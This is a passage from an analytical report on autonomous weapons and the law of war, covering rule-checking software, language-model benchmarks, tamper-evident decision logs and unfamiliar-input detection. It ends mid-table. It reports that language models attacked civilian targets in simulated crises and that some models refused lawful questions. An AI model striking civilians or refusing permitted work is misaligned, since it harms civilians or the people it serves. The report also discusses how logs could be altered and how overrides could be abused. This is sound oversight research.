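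In the other scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a guided bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The aircraft also carried Hellfire missiles. In the team's invented figures, a Hellfire endangered civilians within 20 feet and had a 20 per cent chance of neutralising a small convoy, while the bomb endangered civilians within 2,000 feet and had a 90 per cent chance. A military lawyer might want to weigh the two weapons against each other, since choosing a different weapon is one of the precautions the law requires. The published algorithm would not have made that comparison, because it starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one that gives an acceptable result.

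The simulations show that the program could apply its rules in the right order when its inputs were correct, but not that sensors could supply such inputs. The governor received statements such as "target is discriminated" as evidence, and the team said it was assuming that sufficiently accurate identification would become possible. Two worked examples also give no error rate. Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design, since researchers get "little or no feedback" after handing in such projects.

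### Tests of language models on the law of war

Recent experiments have mostly tested language models, which armed forces are considering for planning and advice. The results depend heavily on what the researchers ask the models to do.

Models do well when they only have to recognise a rule. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from official US texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. Language models from three families drafted the questions, and people checked the answers. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small model, to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The sample questions have three options, so random guessing would score about 33 per cent.

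One question describes an attack on a valuable target that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer without knowing whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Another question concerns an office's duty to reply to queries about an officer's financial disclosure, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a model makes good decisions about force.

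Refusing a blatantly illegal request is also fairly easy for these models. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the Mavi experiment, in which most models refused more than 90 per cent of 322 prompts and the best, including GPT-4o, refused over 98 per cent. The paper warns that this behaviour is fragile and might not persist in long exchanges or when a model has more autonomy.

The results differ when a model has to choose actions itself. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises, 30 for each of three models. In each, one model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included strikes on five military, five dual-use and five civilian targets. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power plants, serve both soldiers and civilians. The civilian targets included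 a hospital and a refugee camp.

At least one civilian strike occurred in about two-thirds of the runs with LLaMA-3.1, a third of those with GPT-4o and a sixth of those with Gemini-2.5. The average numbers per run were 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90. A deliberate strike on a purely civilian target is a violation even if it happens once, though these averages are small fractions of the 252 actions available in a run, and choosing at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose during the runs, from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

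GPT-4o tied for first on knowledge of the rules and refused nearly all the openly illegal requests, yet it attacked civilian targets in a third of the simulations. The three experiments may have used different versions of the model, and Drinkall acknowledges that making half the options strikes may have encouraged aggression. He also had no human players for comparison. Even so, a good score on a legal quiz is a poor predictor of how a model will choose targets.

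*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models in January and February 2026. It gave each model 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a plan. Military lawyers wrote checklists for the plans, and three language models applied them by majority vote. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92.0 per cent of the points where a legal limit applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0 per cent. Three large open models scored between 75.6 and 82.2 per cent. The three judges were also among the tested models, and two of them had the highest scores, so somebody should repeat the marking with independent judges.

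The three small models scored only 31.0 to 38.5 per cent. They matter for weapons because a munition cut off by jamming cannot reach a large model in a data centre. Compressing the numbers inside the smallest model to save memory reduced its compliance from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. Even after compression, the small models took an average of 17 to 20 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop and met a five-second limit in fewer than 15 per cent of cases.

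Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute most violations to a failure to identify the legal limits that applied. Their evidence is that models that mentioned more of the relevant limits also complied with more of them. With only nine models, this correlation could equally mean that better models are better at both. Their abstract reports that asking models to reason explicitly before answering reduced inadvertent violations.

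### Measurable limits and judgement

Drinkall's count of civilian strikes was simple because his menu labelled every target. In the field, a weapon can check some limits reliably but others not at all. It can easily measure its time in flight, and its position if satellite navigation works. It can also calculate its distance to a listed site, subject to the errors described above. Two competent testers with the same data should agree on whether the munition stayed within these limits.

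Measurable limits protect civilians best where circumstances make the remaining judgement easy. CNAS gives the example of CAPTOR, a US deep-water mine from 1979 that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects under the sea, and friendly submarines knew which areas to avoid. LOCAAS, a flying munition, also had explicit limits, but they left much more to chance. It could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they considered the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially over larger areas or longer flights.

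Identifying hostile intent requires judgement. Many rules of engagement allow soldiers to use force in self-defence against someone who is about to attack. Software can measure the speed of a car approaching a checkpoint and detect that it has ignored a signal to stop. An attacker might behave like this, but so might a frightened driver taking a child to hospital. A programmer can add more indicators, but each is only evidence of intent, and somebody has to decide how much evidence justifies killing the driver.

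Proportionality is harder still, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. The US military has still used numbers for part of the decision. Drinkall, drawing on research by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, writes that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq the defence secretary or the president had to approve any strike expected to kill 30 civilians. A reported threshold for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008 was 35. These thresholds determined who had to make the decision, not whether a strike was lawful, because even five expected deaths could be excessive for a trivial target.

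Version A could use a number in the same way and refer a difficult case to a more senior person. Version B has nobody to refer it to after launch, so its designers could use the number only to prohibit attacks that exceed it. This would block some lawful attacks and still allow disproportionate ones below the limit.

### Missing sites, conflicting rules and unlawful orders

Suppose doctors opened a clinic in a warehouse last week and nobody has added it to the list. The munition finds a radar 200 m from the clinic and 620 m from the nearest listed site. The 500 m check passes, and a log would show compliance with the rule, but the attack breaks the commander's actual order not to attack near hospitals. With version A, the operator might notice ambulances in the video. With version B, only a sensor that recognises signs of a clinic, or planners who update the list during the flight, could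 prevent the attack.

Prohibitions alone cannot conflict as long as the weapon can hold its fire, because doing nothing satisfies all of them. Conflicts arise when a rule requires action. For example, if the munition must attack any radar guiding missiles at evacuation aircraft, it may find one 430 m from a school. Arkin's governor checks prohibitions first, so the munition would hold its fire and the aircraft might be lost. Checking in this order gives the same result every time, which is useful for testing, but the commander may not want that result.

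The commander could add an exception for protecting aircraft. The staff would then have to decide how certain the threat must be and how much danger to the school is acceptable, which again requires a judgment about proportionality. Version A can show the operator both rules and wait, but with version B, someone must decide before launch which rule takes priority. A language model that receives both rules in its instructions might resolve the conflict differently from one run to the next.

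A commander might also order an attack that breaks a stored rule. If the target is 430 m from a listed school, an explicit check will block the attack, but the order may still be lawful because the school may have closed a year ago. A usable system therefore needs an override, which could also be used to carry out an unlawful order. In Arkin's design, operators can override some constraints. He told Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for later review, "which hopefully would discourage soldiers from making illegal engagements". The two-key lock gives stronger protection to rules that come from the law of war. But anyone who can delete the school from the site list can get around the rule without changing it, so the list needs the same protection.

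Language models can refuse orders too, but their refusals do not correspond closely to the law. In Li and colleagues' test, all three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario from post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence was comparable. Johns and colleagues found that some models refused lawful questions, apparently because of words such as "engage". A refusal can also reflect the developer's policy. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design* (2026) discusses a standoff over restrictions that the AI company Anthropic had placed on military use. Anthropic presented the restrictions as keeping such systems within safe and reliable technical limits, not as a rejection of defence work. A military that relies on a model's refusals therefore relies partly on a company's choices, which may be stricter or looser than the law.

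### Can law become code?

Arkin argues for putting the law of war into machines mainly because people often break it. A robot has no need to defend itself, so its designers can program it to hold fire even if it will be destroyed, where a frightened soldier would shoot. Routledge, which publishes his book, describes robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity" as achievable in the future. CNAS adds evidence of human error from an analysis of operations in Afghanistan. The analysis found that mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible, and that people made most of those mistakes. This is good evidence for improving identification but offers little support for encoded rules, because a governor that receives a wrong identification will still apply its rules to the wrong object.

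Bell (2025) makes a historical argument for precise rules in *Navigating the Minefield*, a US Army War College paper. He concludes from the failure of submarine treaties between the world wars that vague principles cannot regulate a new kind of weapon. He wants the United States to adapt its rules of engagement to autonomous weapons and to set strict conditions in advance for those that lose communications. However, even precise rules may not survive a war. Germany and later the United States abandoned restrictions on submarines under the pressure of war, and governments could just as easily change a rule stored in a weapon.

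Opponents reply that legal judgement cannot be reduced to rules. Part of their objection is practical, since nobody can list in advance every circumstance that might make harm excessive or a gesture hostile. Better software could weaken this practical objection, and a machine would not have to be perfect to do better than some soldiers.

The other part concerns who has to judge. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explain that states and experts hold two views of the law of war. On the first view, the law regulates only effects, so a military may use any combination of people and machines whose results are lawful. On the second, it also requires human beings to evaluate and judge, so even a machine with a perfect record would fall short. Tests can inform the first view but cannot settle the choice between them. *The machines must not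 choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the ICRC's blog, calls the matter a moral line and warns that talk of "thresholds" can hide what people are deciding.

That warning applies to the governor's damage table, where a moral choice looks like a technical setting. But a written threshold can also expose a choice. Before the mission, a lawyer can challenge "500 m" more easily than they can challenge an operator's unstated sense of what is near, but only if they can see the figure and know who chose it.

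Encoded rules are most defensible when they can forbid an attack but never justify one. Passing every check would then mean only that a person may consider the attack. This suits version A, provided the operator has the time and information to judge. In version B, passing the last check leads directly to the strike. That is reasonable for a mine in deep water with no civilians nearby, but much less so for a munition searching 100 km² where people live.

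## Traceability

After a strike by the example munition, investigators would want to know which version of the 500 m rule it applied, which list of sites it used and what distance it calculated. Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back to such details. It can be partial. Investigators might, for instance, trace the strike to a software version but find no record of who approved that version. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes the engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines traceability as the "degree to which a relationship can be established" between things such as requirements, parts of a system and tests.

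Traceability differs from transparency, which means that outsiders can see the information. A military can trace every decision a weapon makes and still keep all the records secret. Auditability means that someone independent can check the records against a standard, so that person needs access to them in a searchable format. An explanation gives the reason for a result. A log may contain a radio signal and the score of 0.93 that the software gave it, but an operator would need an explanation to know why the signal scored 0.93.

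According to *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the principle covers how and why people created a system, as well as how it worked. Suppose the munition attacks a civilian weather radar. The flight record can show that the software scored the radar at 0.93, but investigators would need the development record to learn that nobody had included weather radars in the training data.

### Records from development

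Stumborg and colleagues devote one of their 13 groups of questions to records from before a system goes into use. Most concern provenance, the documented origin and history of a component. The developer should be able to show where each item of training data came from, how people labelled it, who changed it, and who authorised access to it. It should also keep every earlier version. Similar questions apply to source code and computer hardware, including any open-source code or data of doubtful origin.

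The same group covers waivers. Officials should record whether a programme bypassed safety rules, ethics policies or tests, and whether a fast-track purchase skipped steps that would have reduced risk. They should also record the conditions that would invalidate an approval. If reviewers approved the munition only for open desert and a commander launched it near a town, the software might have worked as intended. With the approval document, investigators would know to examine the decision to use it there.

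Developers usually keep technical records more carefully than records of approval. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented case in which a bank's chatbot gives a customer bad mortgage advice. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was running, its instructions and settings, and who approved its release. In many current deployments, that information is spread across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. A military that used a language model to recommend targets could have the same difficulty, particularly if a contractor had updated the model between two missions.

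The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), the instruction on AI-assisted programming described earlier, requires some of these records. The evidence that accompanies a product must include the team's record of the AI it used to generate or test the software. For covered software, an automated build process must also produce a verifiable history of the software's origin and a cryptographic chain of custody. Investigators could use these to confirm that the program on the munition came from the source code reviewers had approved.

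It is less clear whether the clause on AI models covers the target recogniser itself. Read literally, it covers a coding assistant that wrote part of the flight software. A lawyer could argue that training a neural network also generates software, so the clause would cover the recogniser's training data too. The instruction also exempts research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use. By then the people who labelled the first images may have left, and any records they did not keep will be missing.

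Traceability also requires linking a model's history to its test results. Tradewind's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist for responsible AI, includes a question about using a traceability matrix to do this. The simplest such matrix is a table with a row for each model version and a column for each test. An empty cell would show, for example, that version 12 of the recogniser went into service without a test that version 11 had passed.

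### One decision record

For the mission itself, Stumborg and colleagues list fields an operational log might need, including time stamps, sensed objects with confidence values, commands received, software versions and their training data, lost connections, malfunctions, and the identities of the operator and commander. Investigators should be able to trace each decision back to these inputs and to the mission orders it was meant to support.

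The table shows how version B of the munition, which attacks without further approval, might record its decision 14 minutes into the flight. The added values are invented. The munition writes ten records a second, so the decision is in record 8,463.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:06.3 UTC, 14 min 6.3 s after launch |
| Weapon and link | Munition 0217; data link working |
| Software | Flight software 3.8; radar recogniser version 12; a digital fingerprint of each |
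| Inputs | Radio signal sample and camera image for this moment; munition's own position |
| Object | Estimated position, with a possible error of 150 m; stationary |
| Identification | Mobile air-defence radar, score 0.93 |
| Rule versions | Mission limits version 5; protected-site list version 17, with 12 sites |
| Score above 0.90 | Passed: 0.93 |
| Inside the search area | Passed: 1.8 km from the nearest edge |
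| At least 500 m from every listed site | Passed: 620 m from site 7, a hospital |
| Action | Attack; dive begins at 09:14:07 |
| Responsible person | Commander C-04, under mission order 112 |
| Link to the log | Fingerprint of record 8,462 |

An investigator could spot the position-error problem described earlier from this record without rerunning any software, because the possible error of 150 m exceeds the 120 m margin. The version number of the mission limits should lead to a separate file that shows who chose 500 m, who approved it, and whether anyone considered position errors. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling civilian AI agents, uses a similar record, with the time, the exact rule versions, the outcome and the result of each rule.

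The munition should also record decisions not to attack, because a log of attacks alone would omit near misses. If it rejected a school bus five minutes before an attack because the score of 0.89 was just below the threshold, the record would show how close it came to a serious mistake.

Version A needs a longer record because the software only proposes the attack and an operator must approve it. Suppose the proposal appears on the screen of operator O-11 at 09:14:08, with a compressed image, the label "air-defence radar", the score and the distance. The operator opens the video for six seconds and approves the attack at 09:14:28. The radar has started to move, so when the munition repeats its checks, it finds a score of 0.94 and a distance of 585 m. The log should contain both sets of checks and the operator's approval, and link the approval to that specific proposal.

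The record should also contain the screen as the operator saw it. The munition's camera may have captured people beside the radar, but the compressed image might have blurred them into the background. The hospital might have been outside the visible part of the map. An investigator who looked only at the original sensor data could blame the operator for missing something the screen never showed. CNA's list of fields covers the operator's decisions and commands but does not explicitly include the display.

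If a proposal was on the screen for twenty seconds, the operator spent at most twenty seconds considering it, and may have spent some of that time looking at another screen or answering a radio call. The record should therefore include how many other proposals were waiting for an answer, though even then it cannot establish what the operator was thinking.

### Detecting changes to the log

A log has little value as evidence if somebody can secretly alter it after a wrongful strike. Engineers can make changes detectable with a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code, often 32 bytes long. The same data always produce the same code, but changing even one digit produces a different one, and with a good function nobody can find other data with the same code. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording what AI agents do, credits Haber and Stornetta with the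 idea of linking such codes in a chain.

If *rᵢ* is record number *i* and *H* is the hash function, the munition calculates

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)*

and stores the result with the record. Each code therefore depends on the current record and all earlier ones. If someone later changes the distance in record 8,463 from 430 m to 620 m, the stored *h*₈₄₆₃ no longer matches the record. Recalculating that code creates a mismatch at record 8,464, and so on to the end of the log.

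A person who controls the entire log can recalculate the whole chain, which an ordinary laptop could do for a 40-minute flight in about a second. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), which concerns AI that tests computer security, therefore requires the system to deposit codes at intervals somewhere its operator cannot rewrite, such as a write-once store or a trusted time-stamping service. A munition that sent one 32-byte code a second for 40 minutes would transmit only 77 kB.

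Whoever keeps the deposited codes should be independent of the people under investigation. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about cloud computing, where customers rely on the provider to protect logs even though the provider may be a party to the dispute. A squadron that kept both the log and the only copy of the codes would pose the same problem. A military inspector-general could hold the codes instead, which would make it harder for the squadron to hide a change but would not protect against a conspiracy higher up. *NovaFabric* has several independent witnesses sign each deposited code, which also prevents a dishonest keeper from showing different versions of the log to different people.

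Even a chain with independent witnesses cannot prove that a record was true when the munition wrote it. If an enemy interferes with satellite navigation and shifts the munition's calculated position by 300 m, the chain will preserve the wrong position. It also cannot prove that the software recorded everything that mattered. If a programmer forgot to log changes to the site list, the chain would still be valid. Records missing from the end of the log can be detected only if someone outside holds a later code. If the log stops at 09:13 but the inspector-general has a code from 09:14:05, records are missing, but the code does not show what they contained.

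### Storage and transmission

The munition cannot transmit everything it records. If its sensors produce 20 megabits of data a second, a 40-minute flight generates 48,000 megabits, or 6 GB. A small memory chip can hold this, but the munition carrying it destroys itself on impact.

Decision records are much smaller than the sensor data. Ten 2 kB records a second take 160 kilobits a second, or 48 MB over the flight. A radio link that carries 100 kilobits a second can send only 30 MB in that time, so it cannot send all the decision records, even without any video or status messages. If the link carried only sensor data, it could send just 0.5 per cent of it.

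The designers therefore have to choose which records the munition sends before impact. It might normally send one decision record a second, which takes 16 kilobits a second and 4.8 MB over the flight, and send every record when a possible target appears. The records it sends need their own chain, because nobody can verify the full chain when nine out of ten records have been destroyed.

The link is too slow to carry most of the sensor data. One second of raw data is 2.5 MB and would occupy the whole link for 200 seconds. In the 20 seconds before an attack, the link can carry 250 kB, enough for the decision record and perhaps two 100 kB compressed images. The designers must choose which images to send and whether to send a short piece of the radio signal instead. An image may show a family beside the radar, but the signal is better evidence of why the software identified a radar.

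Version A sends these images because the operator needs them to make a decision, and the ground station can also keep exactly what it received as a record that survives the impact. Version B sends images only if its designers require it to, and a commander may want radio silence because transmissions can reveal the munition's position. If jamming cuts the link for the last five minutes, investigators may have no record of the attack.

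A rule could forbid version B to attack until the ground station has confirmed receipt of the decision record. This would guarantee some evidence but make the weapon useless under jamming, and jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting version B. Alternatively, another aircraft could record the strike, or the munition could eject a small recorder before the dive. Both add cost, and troops would have to recover the ejected recorder from enemy territory. A programme that rejects all of these options accepts that some attacks will be untraceable, and its senior reviewers should have that decision in writing.

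Stumborg and colleagues ask whether storage or transmission is sufficient for the entire mission, and whether a military keeps its logs beyond the time limit for prosecuting any crime that might have occurred. Deleting old records can break the chain for the remaining ones unless the military keeps the codes needed to verify them, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns.

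### Replay without a reason

If the sensor data survive, investigators can replay the decision by running the same software on the same inputs. This adds little for an explicit rule, because anyone can see that 620 is greater than 500. Replay is more useful for the neural network that produced the score. If version 12 scores the stored signal 0.93 again, the investigators know that the score in the log is genuine. They can also run version 13 on the same signal to check whether the update corrected the error.

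To replay a decision exactly, investigators need the inputs and outputs, the network's weights, the software that prepared the signal for it, and any earlier data that affected the result. If the software makes random choices, they also need the seed, a starting number that determines those choices. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for investigating accidents involving several AI systems, records the seed and a hash of the model, following an earlier system that logged inputs and random choices. Different computer chips can also round numbers slightly differently, which hardly matters for a score of 0.93 but could change the outcome for a score right at the 0.90 threshold.

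Investigators cannot normally find the step at which a trained network applies a rule, so even a perfect replay does not show why the network produced the score. They can record every intermediate result without finding one that means "this is a radar because of its pulse pattern". *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists this opacity among the risks of AI targeting systems and describes the systems as hard for operators to understand or audit.

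Replay lets analysts change one part of the input and measure how the score changes, but they need the original input to do this. If only a compressed image survived, the network might give it a score of 0.88 rather than the logged score, and analysts could not tell whether the compression or a fault in the log had caused the difference. The choice of what to transmit therefore also limits what anyone can learn about the network later.

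### Records as proof of human control

Militaries would keep most of these logs for their own use. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed using similar records to show other countries that a person had ordered an attack. Gubrud and Altmann both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which favours a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

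They argued that inspectors could not verify such a ban by examining weapons. An armed drone with human approval may already be able to find, identify and track targets, so making it fully autonomous might require only a software change. The two versions would look identical in a hangar. They thought it would be virtually impossible to prove that a weapon had no hidden autonomous mode, and that governments would consider the attempt far too intrusive. They suggested checking individual attacks afterwards instead.

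The operator's console would record the video and other data shown to the operator, the commands it received, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. A second camera would record the operator's hands on the controls and the operator's view of the console. The record of the engagement would consist of the data from just before and during the commands to select and attack a target, and the state would keep this record itself.

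Gubrud and Altmann describe a sealed device on the console that would calculate a hash of the record and store it with the time of the attack command. They call the device a "glass box" because everyone would know its hardware and software. The hash and time stamp together form what they call a "use of force identifier". Inspectors from a treaty organisation would regularly collect these identifiers and check that the boxes were working. After a suspicious attack, the organisation could ask the state for the full record, perhaps in encrypted form, and test it against the identifier.

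A second glass box on the weapon would detect a missile launch or gunshot and record its time. It would also receive the identifier from the console. If the command came before the shot, and both boxes contained the same identifier, inspectors would have evidence that this weapon had been in contact with this console.

The design makes forgery difficult because a state would have to prepare false evidence before the attack. A video filmed afterwards would not match the stored hash. However, the records are weaker evidence of an operator's judgement than of the operator's actions, since someone who approves every proposal within a second would still produce valid identifiers. Gubrud and Altmann try to prevent this with a separate standard that requires the commander to have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. Version A would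 fail that standard if its image was too poor to identify the radar without the software's label.

The weapon's glass box also suits a drone that returns to base better than a munition that explodes. Version A could transmit the box's time stamp and hash before impact, which would take well under a second on a working link. Otherwise, inspectors would have only the console's half of the evidence.

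A larger gap is that a state could use a weapon it had never registered. A matching record can clear a state of a false accusation, but without one, the state can deny that the weapon was its own or claim that the data were lost. Gubrud and Altmann would also rely on forensic investigation of suspicious incidents. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) likewise favours checks after an attack and draws on experience with drone forensics. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) repeats the argument that secure records can help prove human control.

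Governments may not accept the scheme. Gubrud and Altmann assumed that treaty members would allow inspections if these revealed very little and cost a reasonable amount. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, concludes that the most durable verification systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way of detecting it. The second condition probably applies to autonomous weapons, since they may differ from other weapons only in their software. The first is doubtful as long as major arms producers oppose a binding treaty. Even general language on the subject has been hard to keep in the UN text. At the expert group's session of 2 to 6 March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, asked the group to restore wording on traceability and explainability.

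### Secrecy, capture, cost and blame

Governments have good reasons to keep these logs secret, since a rival could use them to learn how well a sensor works or what a commander regards as a protected site. Giving outsiders only hashes avoids most of this risk, and Gubrud and Altmann point out that a thief who stole the treaty organisation's database would get "only strings of gibberish". That is true of records containing video, but a short record is easier to guess. If a rival knew every field except the distance, it could try all 10,000 whole-metre values up to 10 km and see which one produced the right hash. Adding a long secret random number to each record before hashing it prevents this. But investigators cannot use a hash until the government releases the record, so secrecy remains an obstacle where the government can refuse.

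An enemy might also recover a munition that failed to explode. Engineers can protect its log with public-key encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and another decrypts them. The munition would carry only the encryption key, so it could write records that neither it nor the enemy could read. The rules are harder to protect because the munition has to read them in flight. An enemy who extracted the 500 m limit could park radars 450 m from hospitals. That risk would exist even if the munition kept no log, so it is a weak reason for not keeping one.

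The cost of traceability depends on which records a military wants to keep. Six gigabytes of memory is cheap, but a faster link that resists jamming, a recoverable recorder and staff to examine the results are not. Ojewale and colleagues say their audit software could be added to common language-model workflows with modest overhead, but those workflows run on ordinary computers with power and a network connection. A military could reasonably log everything on a reusable drone and accept a small set of transmitted records from a cheap munition. Omitting development records to save money would be harder to justify, since they are kept on the ground and one set covers thousands of identical munitions.

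Operators may fear that commanders will use the logs only to blame them. Version A's record makes this easy because it contains a name, an approval and a time of 20 seconds. It omits the engineer who treated the hospital as a point on a map and the official who waived a test. Ojewale and colleagues would record approvals, waivers and the reasons for them alongside the technical data, making it possible to trace responsibility beyond the operator.

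A good log can also clear an operator. *AUDITA* describes an older method called PeerReview, in which computers sign all their messages in tamper-evident logs. The method guarantees that a false accusation against a correctly behaving computer can always be refuted. Similarly, a saved screen image could help clear an operator whose display never showed the ambulances. The image protects the operator only if their lawyer can obtain it, so the rules on access matter as much as the recording. CNA's questions include whether people who examine the logs can report concerns without fear of retaliation, and whether the military uses the logs for training and improvement as well as accountability.

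### Testing whether a log is complete

Testers can begin by deliberately damaging copies of a log. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* sets out tests in which testers remove, alter or reorder records, substitute evidence, cut off the end of the log, or rebuild the whole chain. The verification software must detect every change, but it can detect a complete rebuild only if someone has stored codes outside the system.

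These tests show whether anyone can change the log unnoticed after the munition has written it. To find events that the munition never recorded, testers need an independent account of what happened. They could fly an inert munition over a test range, with cameras and tracking instruments that do not depend on its software, and stage events such as a radar switching on, a vehicle entering the 500 m zone, a new site list, a lost link and an operator's rejection. The testers would then look for each event in the log and compare the logged time, distance and rule version with their own records.

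As with the fault messages described earlier, if the system correctly records all of 299 randomly chosen events, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it records at least 99 per cent of events correctly. The claim covers only the kinds of events and conditions tested, so the tests should include full memory, a brief loss of power and a crowded scene that overloads the processor.

A fixed recording rate also makes missing records obvious. At ten records a second, a full flight should produce 24,000 numbered records. Testers cannot detect an empty field or a false value from the numbering, so they still need to compare the records with outside instruments. For version A, a separate camera should film the operator's screen so that testers can check whether the stored display matches the real one.

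The last seconds before impact need their own test because investigators need that data most and the munition has the least time to send it. With an inert munition, testers can recover the full log and compare it with what reached the ground station. They should then give a team that did not watch the flight only the data that would have survived a real explosion. For a random sample of decisions, the team has to identify the inputs, the software version, the result of each rule and the responsible person. If testers cut the link to version B before the attack, the team may have only the launch settings and the commander's order.

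## Safe states when instructions run out

When the link to the munition fails, investigators lose part of the record, and the munition can no longer receive a response. It then needs a fallback, a change from normal operation to a safe state. Engineers have to decide before launch which conditions will trigger it. Even a well-chosen safe state gives no protection if the software does not detect that its instructions have run out.

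### Five ways to run out of instructions

An expired time or area limit is the easiest case, since the software needs only a clock and an estimate of the munition's position. The clock is more reliable. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, the munition must estimate its position from its speed and heading, and the error grows with time. Once the error could be 400 m, the munition may be outside the boundary even if its estimated position is 300 m inside.

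Software detects a lost link by counting missing signals. If the ground station sends one every second, a three-second limit will trigger a fallback whenever the munition passes behind a hill. If the munition flies at 120 km/h, a one-minute limit lets it travel 2 km on old orders. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a system can monitor its link constantly, even when nobody is directing it, and identify conditions that might cut the link. For example, a munition with a terrain map could avoid a valley where it would lose contact.

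An order can also be ambiguous. Suppose an operator orders an attack on "the radar north of the bridge", but there are two radars there. If the order has fixed fields for the type of target and the area, the software can count the matching objects and ask for clarification unless there is exactly one. Free text is riskier, because a language model might pick one of the radars without reporting that two matched.

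When no rule applies, software can default to forbidding any attack the rules do not expressly permit, much as Arkin's governor requires an active obligation before it permits lethal force. This default works only for gaps that the software can represent. If the crew of a targeted radar comes out waving a white cloth and the software has no category for surrender, every check passes and the default does not stop the attack.

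Surroundings unlike anything in the tests are the hardest to detect, especially for learned systems. A system can check a clock against a fixed time limit, but nobody can list everything that was missing from the training data.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A trained recogniser assigns whatever it receives to one of the classes it knows. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows a giraffe that a detector labelled as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. A weather radar misclassified with similar confidence would have passed the munition's threshold of 0.90.

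Researchers therefore add a second score for how well an input fits the training data. They call this out-of-distribution detection. Lee and colleagues take the features that the network has computed for an object and measure their distance from the average features of each known class. They then compare the result with *n* reference objects from known classes that appear at a similar size in the image. If *k* of these fit no better than the new object, its rank is

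*u = (1 + k) / (n + 1)*

A low rank means few known objects fit as badly. The giraffe ranked 0.002 and a real horse 0.92, so rejecting everything below 0.05 would exclude the giraffe and keep the horse.

Objects need to be compared with others of similar size because small or partly visible objects fit worse even when they are familiar. In a set of driving images, using a single threshold for all objects produced false-alarm rates that ranged from zero to 37 per cent between groups. Ranking objects within groups defined by size and by whether they touched the image's edge narrowed the range to 3 to 6 per cent. For a munition, a single threshold could mean constant false alarms for distant objects and hardly any warnings for close ones.

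The method limits false alarms as long as the reference objects resemble those the system encounters in use, but it does not limit misses. When Lee and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of known objects, their system still missed between 14 and 44 per cent of unknown ones, depending on the datasets, including a zebra that resembled a horse.

Lookalikes are the main danger for a weapon, since a civilian radar may send signals similar to those of an air-defence radar. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tests such difficult cases with 655 photographs that a widely used image collection had filed under one of its 1,000 classes, although they belonged to none. When set to accept 95 per cent of images from known classes, every combination of model and detector let through at least 51 per cent of these photographs. On 11 older test sets, the best detectors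 for one strong model let through between 1 and 48 per cent.

When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave their best model the correct names of the unknown objects, it missed only 6 per cent of them. Much of the difficulty is therefore in anticipating which objects might appear. Planners could list the civilian radars in the region and have developers train the detector to separate them from military ones, although this would not cover a type that nobody thought of.

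Results can also depend on which trained copy of a model a military fields. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compares copies of a model on radar images of military vehicles. Four copies each flagged between 48 and 92 per cent of the same 1,345 images as outliers, although the models on average classified these images very well. An image flagged as an outlier can still be easy to recognise, so many alarms would be needless.

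### What the error rates mean in 1,000 encounters

Suppose a group of munitions has 1,000 encounters with objects that the software must assess, and 20 of these (2 per cent) are unfamiliar because they lie outside the tested conditions. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the unfamiliar encounters flags 18 and misses 2. If it also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the 980 familiar ones, it flags another 49. The munitions then fall back 67 times, and 49 of those fallbacks, or nearly three in four, are needless.

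The 90 per cent catch rate is optimistic. The table keeps the other assumptions but replaces this rate with the published results, which come from ordinary photographs and driving images, not weapon sensors.

| Catch rate taken from | Unfamiliar, caught | Unfamiliar, missed | Needless fallbacks | All fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
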